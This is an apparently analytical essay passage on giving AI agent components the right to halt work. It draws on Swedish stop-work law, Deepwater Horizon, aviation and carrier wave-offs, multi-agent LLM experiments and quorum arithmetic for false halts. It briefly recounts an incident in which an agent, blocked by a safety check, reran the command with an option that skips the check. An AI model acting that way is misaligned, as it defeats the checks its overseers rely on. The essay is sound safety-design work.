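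The Swedish paper workers' union, Pappers, has a stop form, *Skyddsombudsstopp enligt 6 kap 7 § arbetsmiljölagen* (2024), on which the representative writes down the danger, what might happen if work continues and any proposed remedy. The representative also records whether they spoke to management before the stop, and what management thought and why. An employer who disagrees can ask the Authority for a review. According to the Swedish brochure *Skyddsombud*, the Authority then either prohibits the work or lifts the stop, and the losing side can appeal to a court. The representative is not liable for damage that the stop causes.

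Norway's Working Environment Act, Ontario's Occupational Health and Safety Act and Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act provide for related arrangements.

| | What representatives may stop | Who settles a dispute | What happens to a representative who gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Work that seriously and immediately threatens life or health | The Work Environment Authority, then the courts | No liability for damage caused by the stop |
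| Norway | Work that puts life or health in immediate danger, if nothing else can avert it at once | The Labour Inspection Authority | No liability for the employer's losses |
| Ontario | Dangerous work, normally only if a worker-side and an employer-side representative agree | A government inspector | The labour board may act against reckless or bad-faith use, or failure to use the power |
| Australia | Work that exposes the representative's group to a serious and imminent risk | An inspector, at either side's request | A court or tribunal may disqualify a representative who acted for an improper purpose |

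Ontario usually requires two members to agree before work stops, one representing the workers and one representing the employer. This makes unnecessary stops less likely, but it also makes dangerous work more likely to continue, because one reluctant member can block a stop until an inspector arrives. Ontario also treats a reckless failure to stop dangerous work as misconduct, which is unusual. In Australia, a representative must have completed training before ordering a stop, and must first try to settle the matter with the employer unless the danger is too urgent.

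The Swedish and Norwegian statutes set no fixed deadline for the authority's decision, but work stays suspended until it rules, so delay costs the employer money and gives him a reason to ask for a quick ruling. At Whirlpool, by contrast, the reprimands stayed in the two men's files while the case went through three courts, and the company had little reason to hurry. A designer who gives AI components a halt right also has to decide what should happen while a halt is in dispute.

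### How many stops are false?

The rate of false halts among Swedish stops could in principle be measured, because an official body with no stake in the work rules on the contested ones. Aktuellt i Politiken's *Över 1 000 strider om skyddsombudsstopp* reports that employers have asked the Authority to lift a stop more than 1,000 times over a period of years. Calculating the rate would also require the result of each review and the number of stops that employers accepted without complaint, which are presumably the better-founded ones.

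Even with the results, a lifted stop shouldn't be counted as a false one. The Authority may lift a stop because it served its purpose and the employer has repaired the machine, or because the danger was real but fell short of "serious and immediate". Ontario's figures would also be misleading, because inspectors mainly see refusals that the worker and supervisor couldn't settle. The share that inspectors uphold would therefore understate how often workers are right.

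The Swedish count gives a rough idea of how common disputes are. Union figures in a 2024 report by Arbetsmiljöverket (the same Authority under its Swedish name), *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud*, add up to about 96,000 safety representatives. If 1,000 disputes had all fallen in one year, there would have been only about one for every 96 representatives. Spread over several years, they are rarer still. So giving tens of thousands of people the power to stop their colleagues' work has evidently not swamped the Authority with disputes. The count can't show whether representatives stop work as often as they should.

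### The test that nobody stopped at Macondo

People who have the right to stop a job may not use it for at least four reasons. They may not recognise the hazard, may feel pressure to finish, may fear reprisal, or may have already had a warning dismissed by someone more senior. A stronger legal right helps with only some of these.

On April 20, 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Transocean, which owned the rig, had a policy that let anyone aboard stop an unsafe job. That night the well blew out, and the explosion and fire killed eleven people.

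The best chance to stop came earlier in the evening, during a negative pressure test. The crew lowered the pressure inside the well to see whether the cement at the bottom would keep oil and gas out. If it did, the pressure in the drill pipe would stay at zero once they had bled it off. Instead it kept coming back and eventually reached 1,400 pounds per square inch. *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the presidential commission that investigated the spill, describes how the men on the rig discussed the reading. One of them attributed it to a "bladder effect", meaning that heavy fluid higher up was pressing on what lay below. They then ran the test again through a different pipe, saw no flow and accepted the result, although nobody had properly explained the 1,400 pounds. The experts the commission consulted rejected the bladder theory.

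The crew noticed the abnormal reading but did not recognise it as a sign that the well was leaking. According to the commission, neither BP nor Transocean had a procedure for running or interpreting this test or had formally trained its people to do so. The crew had nothing like Toyota's standardised work to check the test against, so they could try to explain away a bad reading instead of stopping.

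There was also pressure to finish, with the well nearly six weeks late and more than $58 million over budget. The commission found that many of the decisions that added risk also saved time or money, whether or not anyone intended that trade. It is hard to say how much the pressure mattered that night, because a crew that believed the test had succeeded had no reason to stop, even if the well had been ahead of schedule.

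The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, also examined Macondo and raised the concern that stop-work authority may shift liability to workers. The 2013 offshore rule shows how this could happen, because it gives everyone aboard the responsibility as well as the authority to stop dangerous work. After an accident, a company could point out that any of a hundred people might have stopped the job and none did. But a deckhand can't see the pressure in a drill pipe, and he would have had little basis for overruling the men who were interpreting it. The right to stop works much better for hazards workers can see, such as a frayed rope, than for a failing cement barrier several miles down. Swedish law avoids part of this problem. Safety representatives can stop a job, but according to *Skyddsombud* they have no responsibility of their own for the working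 environment, so they don't become answerable for every job they let continue.

### Why pilots continue unstable approaches

Airlines have tried to take the judgement out of the decision to abandon a landing. A typical policy sets a height, often 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather, by which an aircraft must be at the right speed, on the right path and ready to land. If it isn't, the approach is unstable and the pilots must climb away and try again (a "go-around"), without having to prove that a crash is likely.

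The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit that studies aviation accidents, found that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in the required go-around. Pilots continue the other 97% towards a landing, which makes the missed-halt rate 97% under the airlines' own rule. This is much better evidence than the Swedish count because aircraft record their speed and height, so researchers can find the approaches that pilots should have abandoned as well as those they did.

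The rate is far lower when measured against actual danger, because nearly all of these landings end safely. Those safe landings are probably the main reason pilots continue. A pilot who lands from an unstable approach arrives on time, taxis to the gate as usual and concludes that the limits are stricter than necessary. A go-around uses extra fuel, delays everyone on board and carries some risk of its own. The Foundation found that about one in ten go-around reports describes a potentially hazardous outcome. Its surveys also found that pilots who had continued an unstable approach tended to consider it less risky and to think the company's limits were unrealistic.

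The pull of a nearly finished task, together with a long record of getting away with it, is probably a more likely explanation for most of the 97% than failure to notice the problem or fear of punishment. Some pilots may not notice that they are outside the limits, particularly when they are busy, but the criteria are numbers on instruments in front of two trained people. Many airlines promise not to penalise a pilot for going around. AI workers also operate under instructions to complete a task, so a hazard that becomes visible at the last step would put them in a similar position.

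### When the caller expects to pay for it

The two men at Whirlpool lost part of a night's pay and had reprimands put on their records. Their colleagues would have noticed, and a reprimand can make other workers hesitate to stop work even if a court later overturns it.

The presidential commission reports that in a survey of the Deepwater Horizon's crew a few weeks before the blowout, 46% of respondents felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The question was about other people's fear, so the figure doesn't show how many respondents were afraid themselves. The reviewers also judged the rig relatively strong in many core aspects of safety management. A company can apparently manage safety quite well in general while much of its crew doubts that it is safe to speak up.

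Sweden protects representatives by law, but people may already fear the consequences when deciding whether to volunteer for the role. For its 2024 report, Arbetsmiljöverket had a polling company hold focus groups with 54 people from unions and employers' organisations. Participants from the blue-collar unions said that potential candidates worried about falling out with managers and colleagues, and that people in some workplaces see the representative as a troublemaker, so those without a secure contract fear for their jobs. Groups from the white-collar and professional unions also mentioned conflict with employers and insecure employment, and the employers' groups agreed that the role can have a bad reputation.

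The organisations chose the people who gave these opinions, and the opinions concern taking on the role, not using the power to stop work. Participants also mentioned lack of time and training. Still, the number of representatives in the blue-collar unions fell by just over 15%, from 64,400 in 2012 to 54,500 in 2020, while the other unions gained some representatives. The figures don't show whether fear caused the decline. But if fewer people take the role where jobs are physically dangerous and contracts insecure, the right to stop work is weakest where workers most need it.

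Fear is also easy to confuse with a sensible doubt about whether anyone will respond, as at Ford's Dearborn plant. A promise of no reprisals addresses the fear but doesn't help a worker who expects the foreman to listen politely and then order the job to continue.

### Warnings that other people ignore

At least one crew member raised a safety concern in all but two of the 172 aviation accidents that Noort, Reader and Gillespie studied in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (2021). They were testing an assumption made by many safety programmes, that accidents happen because somebody stayed silent. They coded each turn of conversation in transcripts of the cockpit voice recordings, marking where crew members raised a concern and how others responded.

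The sample contains only accidents, so it can't show how often a warning works. When a first officer says the aircraft is too low and the captain climbs, there is usually no crash and no published transcript. Some of the warnings may have come too late to act on. But the 170 accidents in which someone voiced a concern show that speaking up often fails to prevent an accident. The researchers also found that the way colleagues listened, and how readily people in a given culture accept differences in power, helped explain how crews spoke up. They concluded that training people to speak up is not enough unless their superiors are trained to listen.

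Of the four causes, this is the most encouraging for halt rights, because a binding halt takes effect whether or not the listener is persuaded. A first officer's warning is usually advisory, as was everything Deemer and Cornwell told their superintendent. At Macondo, the people in charge had persuaded themselves that the test was good, so a halt right would have made little difference unless someone who understood the reading better had held the right and used it.

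Even after a binding halt, somebody eventually has to decide whether work may resume, and that person still needs to listen to the workers. A recent Swedish case, which involved a complaint rather than a stop, shows how an outside reviewer can miss what workers know. Arbetet's *Facket besvikna på Arbetsmiljöverket efter lagrets larm* (2026) reports that safety representatives at a warehouse of the grocery company Ica had repeatedly told management about stress, real-time monitoring and targets so tight that workers had no time to go to the toilet. According to a regional representative, management wanted to know who had said what, and the meetings felt like interrogations. In December 2025 the safety representatives turned to the Swedish Work Environment Authority.

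The Authority held two inspections, one in an office at the warehouse and one by video call, and closed the case without sending anyone to talk to the workers on the warehouse floor. Its inspector told Arbetet that she found the representatives credible when they described how stressed people felt. But the legal question was whether the employer had a system for examining and reducing risks, and Ica had one. An official at the Authority added that it can examine only what representatives demand, so the wording of a complaint matters. One representative admitted that theirs had not been in perfect bureaucratic Swedish. An AI worker that halts a job with a vague explanation could lose its case in the same way if the person with restart authority reads only that explanation and the planner's tidy account of the work, without opening the settings file.

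## How high-reliability organizations let the person who knows decide

One way to keep managers from dismissing a good warning is to let the person who knows most about a problem decide what to do, regardless of rank. The best-known accounts of this practice come from research on high-reliability organizations, which do complicated and dangerous work every day with very few serious failures. Using this practice in a system of AI agents requires a way to tell which model has the most expertise on a problem, and recent experiments suggest that the models themselves are bad at identifying it.

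### From aircraft carriers to a management principle

In 1984 three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying high-reliability organizations, including air traffic control and electricity networks. One of them, Todd La Porte, a political scientist and former Marine Corps pilot, secured places for the team on two U.S. Navy aircraft carriers, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*.

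*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes an aircraft carrier that relied less on formal orders than the researchers had expected. Officers from different units plan the next day's flights by arguing with one another, and a superior settles the matter by direct order only in the rare case that they get stuck. On the flight deck, events can move too fast for a chain of command, so even the lowest-ranking sailor has the authority and the obligation to suspend flight operations immediately if circumstances warrant it. Superiors may review or criticise the decision later, but they don't punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right.

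In *Managing the Unexpected*, the organizational theorists Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned such observations into five general principles, the last of which is deference to expertise. *High reliability organizations* (2019) summarises the other four as noticing weak signals, avoiding extreme simplification, paying close attention to operations and staying resilient. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, has circulated an adapted version in which decisions "migrate" to the people with the expertise to make them, especially when the pace of work picks up.

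### A carrier landing

An aircraft lands on a carrier by catching a steel cable with a hook under its tail. A landing signal officer (LSO), who stands on a platform beside the landing area, watches each approach and talks to the pilot by radio. The LSO on duty holds a switch, called a pickle, that turns on the wave-off lights. A wave-off is an order to abandon the landing. The pilot goes to full power, climbs away and tries again.

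The LSO or the control tower may order a wave-off, and the pilot must obey. *Ships Brief* (2001), a Navy training guide, lists the usual reasons, such as people or aircraft in the landing area, a pitching deck, or an approaching aircraft that is too high or has its landing gear up.

In practice, anyone within earshot of the LSO can trigger a wave-off too. In a quiz for LSOs, CNATRA (2003), the Navy's air training command, asks what to do if an aircraft is on final approach and somebody yells "waveoff!" The right answer is to wave the aircraft off immediately and talk about it afterwards. One of the wrong answers is to look around for who yelled and decide whether that person is credible. According to the answer key, there is never any need to second-guess the call, "no matter who makes it".

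The rule makes sense because aircraft approach fast and a mistaken call does little harm. At 120 knots an aircraft covers about 200 feet a second, so it would come 1,000 feet closer while an LSO spent five seconds checking on the caller. If the caller was wrong, the pilot loses some fuel and a few minutes. Late calls are riskier. CNATRA tells LSOs to call early and warns that a late wave-off for an aircraft that is too high and already close to the ship can end in a dangerously long "bolter", in which the hook misses the cables and the pilot has to take off again.

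Airline pilots judge their own approaches and continue nearly all the unstable ones. On an aircraft carrier, a landing signal officer (LSO) judges the approach and has no landing to complete. That difference probably helps, although the Navy's manuals give no figures for how many bad approaches LSOs let through.

The person who calls a wave-off has no say in when the aircraft tries again. According to the U.S. Navy's *CV NATOPS Manual* (2004), the air officer has overall control of the landing pattern, and the landing signal officer (LSO) controls each approach only in its last stage, under the air officer's supervision. After a wave-off, the pilot goes back into the pattern, where the air officer may change the landing order. A senior LSO remains responsible for everything that happens on the platform, as CNATRA (2005) specifies for training flights.

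La Porte and Paula Consolini described this shift in authority in 1991. As Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* summarises their finding, rank counts in ordinary times, but the hierarchy "suspends itself under load" and leaves the decision to whoever is nearest the problem. People can tolerate the suspension because they all know who will be in charge again a few minutes later.

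### Who counts as the person who knows

Many hospitals have built safety programmes on the five principles, often simplifying the fifth. Astion, in *Deferring to Expertise in a High-Reliability Laboratory*, quotes a U.S. health agency's view that the people closest to the work know the most about it. That is often true, but operations on the carrier don't depend on it.

According to *Ships Brief*, student pilots may not wave themselves off (abort their own landing) once the landing signal officer (LSO) has acknowledged their report that they can see the landing light. The pilot is closest to the landing, but the LSO is better placed to judge it. The training text *Landing Signal Officer* explains that he can see an aircraft developing a trend that may lead to a poor landing.

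The LSOs on the platform also watch for different things. A backup LSO tells the controlling LSO how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and CNATRA's historical data show that this information matters most as the aircraft crosses the edge of the deck. Everyone else has to stand behind a blast shield, and if the platform gets crowded, the senior LSO sends people away.

Deference to expertise therefore means deferring to whoever knows most about the problem at hand, not to the lowest-ranked or most accomplished person present, and not giving everyone an equal vote. An airline captain is usually a better pilot than the first officer, but if only the first officer is looking at the altimeter, he knows more about the aircraft's height. At Macondo, the men who misread the pressure test were close to the work but weren't experts in the problem.

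The wave-off rule goes further, because nobody has to identify the expert. A shout from an unknown voice is enough to stop the landing. The Navy requires expertise and rank only for the decision to let landings continue. This division is useful for AI agents because honouring every call to stop is much easier than finding out in a few seconds which caller is best informed.

### Doubts about the theory

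The Berkeley team chose organizations that seemed to succeed and had no comparison group of carriers with bad records. Those carriers might also have let sailors stop flight operations, so nobody can tell whether the rule contributed to success. Roberts later acknowledged in *Organizing for Reliability* that the subunits the team studied didn't necessarily represent the larger organizations.

The 1987 article reports that the *Enterprise*, one of the two carriers the team followed most closely, had recently run aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, and suggests that an unusually demanding exercise may have been partly to blame. It adds that the navigation bridge operates under more formal and traditional rules than the flight deck, and that Roberts thought a right to stop like the flight deck's would help there. The ship ran aground despite its superb flight deck, but one grounding can't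 establish that she was right.

Defenders can cite the Navy's own count of aircraft destroyed, which Flight Safety Australia gives as 776 in 1954 and seven in 2015. But much else changed over those sixty years, including the aircraft, the shape of the deck and the landing lights, so the drop is weak evidence for the effect of rules about who may stop a landing. The arresting gear provides more specific evidence. Crews must set four engines, which absorb the force of the landing, for each aircraft's weight and speed. By April 1987 the *Enterprise* had made 250,000 arrested landings, or about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft. As many as a dozen people in different parts of the ship may listen as the crew reads out the settings. This record is good evidence for cross-checking, though it doesn't isolate the effect of deference.

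Such reliability is also expensive. A carrier replaces almost its whole crew about every forty months, so the Navy trains people continuously. When it shortened one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, Rochlin and colleagues saw higher risks to crew and equipment. Some units also normally work below capacity so that they can take over if another unit fails. The researchers argue that carriers get much of this protection cheaply by teaching people to do jobs besides their own. An AI developer can run a second copy of a model for very little money, but a copy with the same training and the same view of the task is a much weaker check than a sailor who learned the job on another ship.

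The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a more basic doubt. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and failures spread too quickly for anyone to contain. People on the spot need to make decisions to handle the unforeseen interactions, but fast-spreading failures require strict central control, and Perrow thought an organization could not have both. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied the safety of American nuclear weapons, found many close calls behind an apparently excellent record and argued that backup systems can create new ways to fail.

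The best reply to Perrow's dilemma is to let authority shift with the pace of work, because this allows central control in normal times and local control in an emergency. The reply is only partial, since it works well where someone on the spot can see the hazard and stopping is safe, as in a landing, but less well in a refinery, where shutting down is itself delicate. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers. Reliability also differs from safety. In the database migration, the worker that erased the customer records was perfectly reliable, since it did exactly what its instructions required, but it was not safe.

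A designer can borrow the wave-off rule without settling this dispute. The rule makes sense when the hazard develops quickly and a mistaken wave-off does little harm, and the designer can estimate whether both conditions hold for a particular agent system.

### Experiments with an expert in the team

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models defer to the member who knows most. In one exercise, Lost at Sea, four models had to rank fifteen items by usefulness after a yacht fire. The researchers gave one model the U.S. Coast Guard's expert reasoning about every item. The team then discussed the problem for four rounds, and the majority view became its answer.

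Teams of language models that didn't know which member was the expert made on average 55.6% more ranking error than the expert working alone. When the researchers told the team who the expert was, in wording tuned to encourage deference, the figure was 58.6%, a difference within the margins of error. In a similar exercise about a crash on the moon, the corresponding figures were 78.7% and 81.8%. The study cites earlier research in which human teams matched their expert once they knew who it was, but it didn't test human teams itself. It used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, so current models may do better.

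The transcripts show how teams lost the benefit of their expert's knowledge. In one moon discussion, a team member wanted to move a portable heater up the list, but the expert refused because the spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another member praised the expert's points and then proposed a compromise position for the heater. In the moon exercise and another about a student election, teams whose members compromised more fell further short of their expert's performance (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), while teams whose members deferred did better. The shortfall also grew as team size increased from two to four to eight.

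If a worker warns such a team about a deletion, the members might well compromise by agreeing to go ahead carefully, which a binding halt would not allow.

The same habit offers some protection against sabotage. When the researchers told one member to sabotage the ranking, the team's results barely suffered, possibly because the others diluted that member's views too. A team may therefore treat a lone member's true warning much like a malicious one.

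In a second set of tests, the researchers gave stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 100 questions from each of five standard benchmarks. This time, the expert changed from question to question. The last column below shows the score a team would get if it chose a correct answer whenever at least one member had one.

| Benchmark | Team not told who the expert is | Team told | Best single model | Perfect choice each time |
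|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (broad exam questions) | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% |

The study's abstract misleadingly reports losses of up to 41.1% "even when explicitly told who the expert is". That figure comes from teams that were not told, which scored 28% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 47.5% for perfect choice. Teams that were told scored 36%, about 24% below perfect choice, and they beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. Some of these leads are only a few points, which could be chance with 100 questions.

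Pappu and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble using an expert than finding one. The survival exercises support this, but the benchmarks are less clear. On GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, telling the team who the expert was closed more than half the gap to perfect choice, so not knowing who the expert was made up a large part of the problem. The researchers could name the expert because they had the answer key, which the operator of a working system would not have.

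### Experiments with scattered facts

In a real agent system, several components may each have information the others lack, so that no single one is the expert. Psychologists study this situation with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone shares point to a wrong answer and the group can find the right one only by pooling what each member alone knows.

For *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 such tasks and tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta on them. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that one town is across a bridge and has hotels ready with supplies. Only one agent knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The agents don't know that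 their information differs.

After discussion, the groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, and larger groups did worse. A single model that had all the facts from the start was right 80.7% of the time, so the tasks were not too hard. The agents could use a fact once somebody mentioned it, but they tended to settle on what they all knew and didn't ask what the others might have seen.

The researchers selected most of the tasks so that agents would fail before any discussion and succeed with full information. This guaranteed a low starting point, but it doesn't explain why discussion helped so little.

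People have the same weakness in a milder form. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which human groups discussed shared information substantially more than information only one member had. On three of Li and colleagues' tasks, discussion raised the accuracy of human groups from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. For GPT-4.1, accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% with all the facts. Discussion therefore closed about 54% of the gap for people and about 31% for GPT-4.1.

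### Tying the right to what a component can see

Neither experiment gave a model the power to halt anything, so we can only infer how the results apply to halt rights. They still suggest that it is unwise to let a team of models vote on whose warning deserves attention, or to have an orchestrator rank its workers by expertise during the work.

A designer can more easily determine what each component can observe, because the harness controls which files it may open and which tools it may use. The designer can therefore know in advance that a copying worker will be able to read the migration settings and that the planner will see only summaries. That is a sound basis for letting the copying worker halt the deletion, even if the planner runs on a more capable model.

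A component's stated confidence is a poor basis for a halt right because the harness receives it as more text and has no way to check it. In the evacuation task, an agent could be confident about the town across the bridge because every fact it had heard supported that choice. The agent with the decisive fact might mention it only in passing, or not at all.

The harness should honour a halt at once, as a landing signal officer honours a shout, and require the component to cite evidence a person can check. The copying worker could name the settings file and the address it found there. The engineer can then open the file and see that the deletion step points at the live database, without having to judge whether the worker is smarter than the planner.

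A halt right alone does little when the information needed to recognize a hazard is split among components. An agent that knows only the height of the river has no strong reason to stop an evacuation across the bridge until it learns about the dam. On an aircraft carrier, a dozen people can hear the same settings and catch a number that doesn't fit. Components in an agent system could similarly post their observations to a shared record, which the others would read directly instead of through the planner's summary. Li and colleagues found that a simple, structured communication procedure substantially improved results across model families, although they did not test it with halts.

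## Choosing which components may halt what, and what false halts cost

The information available to a component is a good guide to whether it should have the right to halt a run. The designer must still decide how much a single halt call should stop and whether one call should be enough to stop it. Those choices depend on how often components would halt a run without good reason and how much harm each mistake would do.

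### How much one halt should stop

A halt in the database migration could have any of four scopes. It could hold back a single action, the delete command. It could suspend one component, the deletion worker, along with anything else it was about to do. It could stop a workflow, meaning the deletion and every step that depends on it, while the copying continued. Or it could stop the whole system, all twenty components.

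Blocking only the delete command would have saved the customer records, and wrongly blocking a single action causes little disruption. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate model that checks a programming agent's riskier actions before they run. When it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. On 10,000 real actions from sessions of Anthropic's own employees, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. A wrong block usually leads to one retry, but if every wrong block had ended the session, a session with 100 harmless actions would have had a 33% chance of ending needlessly.

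A halt this narrow is also easy to get around, even without bad intentions. In one incident that Anthropic recounts, an agent's deployment command failed a safety check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. A planner that can't use the delete tool might likewise empty the database with another tool. Anthropic responds to repeated narrow halts with a wider one. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and calls a person. If no person is available, it ends the process.

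A wide halt also stops work that had nothing wrong with it. Perez reports that in June 2026 the U.S. government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models. The company had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned only on July 1. A harness can have the same problem. If all twenty components log in with one shared credential, revoking it to stop the deletion worker also stops the other nineteen. Narrow halts are possible only if someone separated the credentials and job queues beforehand.

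For each scope, the designer can make a single component's halt binding or advisory. The following choices seem reasonable for the migration:

| Scope | What stops | Cost of a false halt | Effect of one component's call |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | The delete command | A retry or a short wait | Binding |
| One component | The deletion worker | One job waits | Binding if the caller can see that worker's job, otherwise advisory |
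| One workflow | The deletion and the steps that depend on it | Several jobs wait and a person has to investigate | Binding if the harm would be severe, otherwise after a second call or a check |
| The whole system | All twenty components | All work stops, and some may need repeating | Advisory, addressed to a person, until somebody confirms it |

An advisory halt makes sense when the component calling it has less information than the recipient about the recipient's work. The copying worker has read the deletion settings, but it has no information about what the other seventeen workers would lose if they stopped halfway. The main exception is a hazard that affects every component at once, such as a leaked credential they all use, because stopping them one by one would be too slow.

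Claude Code treats delegated work in a similar way. A check can block a task when the main agent hands it to a subagent, before any work starts. When the subagent returns its results, the check can only attach a warning, and the main agent decides what to do with it.

### How often a system of twenty would halt by mistake

Suppose each component has a chance *p* of calling a false halt during a run. Its chance of not doing so is 1 − *p*. If the components judge independently of one another, the chance that all *n* of them refrain is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one false halt is

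1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.5%, each component makes one mistaken halt in 200 runs on average. The formula then gives a false-halt rate of 9.5% for a system of twenty components, or nearly one run in ten, and 39% for a system of a hundred. Bringing the rate for twenty components down to 1% would require cutting *p* tenfold, to 0.05%.

The designer can instead require a quorum, so that a halt binds only when at least *k* components have called it. The chance that exactly *j* of them call a false halt is C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* components out of *n*. Adding up these chances for every *j* from *k* to *n* gives the system's false-halt rate:

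Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), for *j* = *k* to *n*

With a quorum of two, a false halt requires two components to make the same mistake in the same run. The chance of that is one in 40,000 for any given pair. Twenty components form 190 pairs, so the chance of a false halt in a run is just under 0.5% (0.45% by the exact formula). Requiring a second caller therefore removes about 95% of false halts.

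It also removes some of the justified ones. Suppose the company runs 100,000 migrations, of which 100 contain a hazard like the wrong deletion address. Five of the twenty components can see the hazard, and each has a 30% chance of noticing it and calling a halt. All these figures are invented, and how often models really do call a halt is the subject of the next section. They are good enough to show how the trade-off works:

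| Callers needed | Hazards stopped, out of 100 | False halts in 99,900 safe runs | Break-even against no halt right | Break-even against needing one more caller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 84 | 9,530 | 113 | 263 |
| Two | 50 | 450 | 9 | 14 |
| Three | 19 | 13 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The chance that all five workers miss a hazard is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so they stop 83 of 100 hazards. The other fifteen components add the 84th, because their false halts occasionally happen to fall on a dangerous run.

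### When a hazard is worth that many false halts

The last two columns of the table compare the harm from one missed hazard with the cost of one false halt. If any single component may stop the system, the company avoids 84 disasters but has 9,530 false halts, or 113 for each disaster avoided. Granting that right is therefore worthwhile if a disaster costs more than 113 times as much as a false halt. Requiring two components to agree lowers the ratio to 9.

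If a company that requires two callers required only one, it would stop 34.6 more hazards but suffer about 9,080 more false halts, or 263 for each extra hazard stopped. One caller is therefore best when a disaster costs more than 263 false halts do, and two callers are best when it costs between 14 and 263 times as much as a false halt. The company should choose by this comparison, not by the fact that 9 is the smaller number.

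Hayashi estimated that each false halt takes five minutes of an engineer's time. At that rate, 263 false halts take about 22 hours, and erasing the live customer records would surely do the company more harm than losing those hours. Any one worker should therefore be able to stop the migration, even though the false halts add up to nearly 800 hours of work over the 100,000 runs. If nobody is on hand at night and each halt loses ten hours, the threshold rises to 2,630 hours, and it is much less obvious that any one worker should be able to stop the migration. The thresholds also depend on how common hazards are. With 10 hazardous runs instead of 100, every ratio in the table would be ten times as high.

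Another way to reduce false halts, with less loss of protection, is to give the right to halt the run only to the five components that can detect the hazard. Letting any one of those five halt the run alone stops 83 hazards instead of 84 and cuts false halts from 9,530 to about 2,470. The break-even ratio against having no halt right drops from 113 to 30, and the ratio for moving from two callers to one drops from 263 to 68. The other fifteen components may be well placed to detect a different hazard, so they should be able to halt the work they can observe, which is another reason to prefer narrow scopes.

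### Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies

Economists worked out the same trade-off for firms that choose investment projects. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compares three ways to decide. In a committee, every member evaluates each project, and the firm accepts it if at least *k* of the *n* members approve. In a hierarchy, each level passes a project upwards only if it approves, so a project needs the approval of all *n* levels. In a polyarchy, approval from any one member is enough.

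Whether twenty components with halt rights act as a polyarchy or a hierarchy depends on what counts as the project. If the project is the halt, they form a polyarchy, because one approval is enough. If the project is the migration, it goes ahead only as long as none of the twenty halts it, which is the acceptance rule of a hierarchy with twenty levels. A designer who thinks of halt rights as a way to spread power may be surprised by how readily the resulting system stops.

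Treating the halt as the project, Sah and Stiglitz's condition says that *k* callers is the best quorum when

*r*^(*n* − *k*) *q*^*k* ≥ β ≥ *r*^(*n* − *k* + 1) *q*^(*k* − 1)

Let *q* be a component's chance of calling a halt in a hazardous run divided by its chance in a safe run, and let *r* be the same ratio for staying silent. β is the ratio of expected harm to expected benefit from halting a run picked at random. It equals the harm from a false halt times the share of safe runs, divided by the harm a correct halt averts times the share of hazardous runs. For the five workers that can see the hazard, *q* is 0.3 / 0.005 = 60 and *r* is about 0.70. Halting on a single worker's call is the best rule as long as β is below *r*^4 × *q*, or 14.7. Since safe runs outnumber hazardous ones 999 to 1, this holds when a disaster does more than 68 times as much harm as a false halt, which matches the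 figure from direct counting.

The condition also shows that the best quorum rises as hazards become rarer. It rises as the group grows too, but by less than the number of members added, so a company that doubles its workforce shouldn't simply keep a quorum of one or require all the new workers to agree.

Some of Sah and Stiglitz's assumptions fit AI components well. The members in their model want the same thing, differ only in judgement, and communicate only a yes or a no, much as a component does when it calls a halt. But Sah and Stiglitz also assume that the members are equally able, whereas fifteen of the twenty components in the migration can't detect the hazard at all.

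The model also treats each member's error rates as fixed. Workers might call for halts more freely when each call needs a second one to take effect, and the quorum would then stop more hazards and cause more false halts than the table shows. Sah and Stiglitz prove that members have no reason to adjust in this way if each approves good projects more than half the time and bad ones less than half the time. Their proof does not cover workers that notice only 30% of hazards.

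### The lone objector

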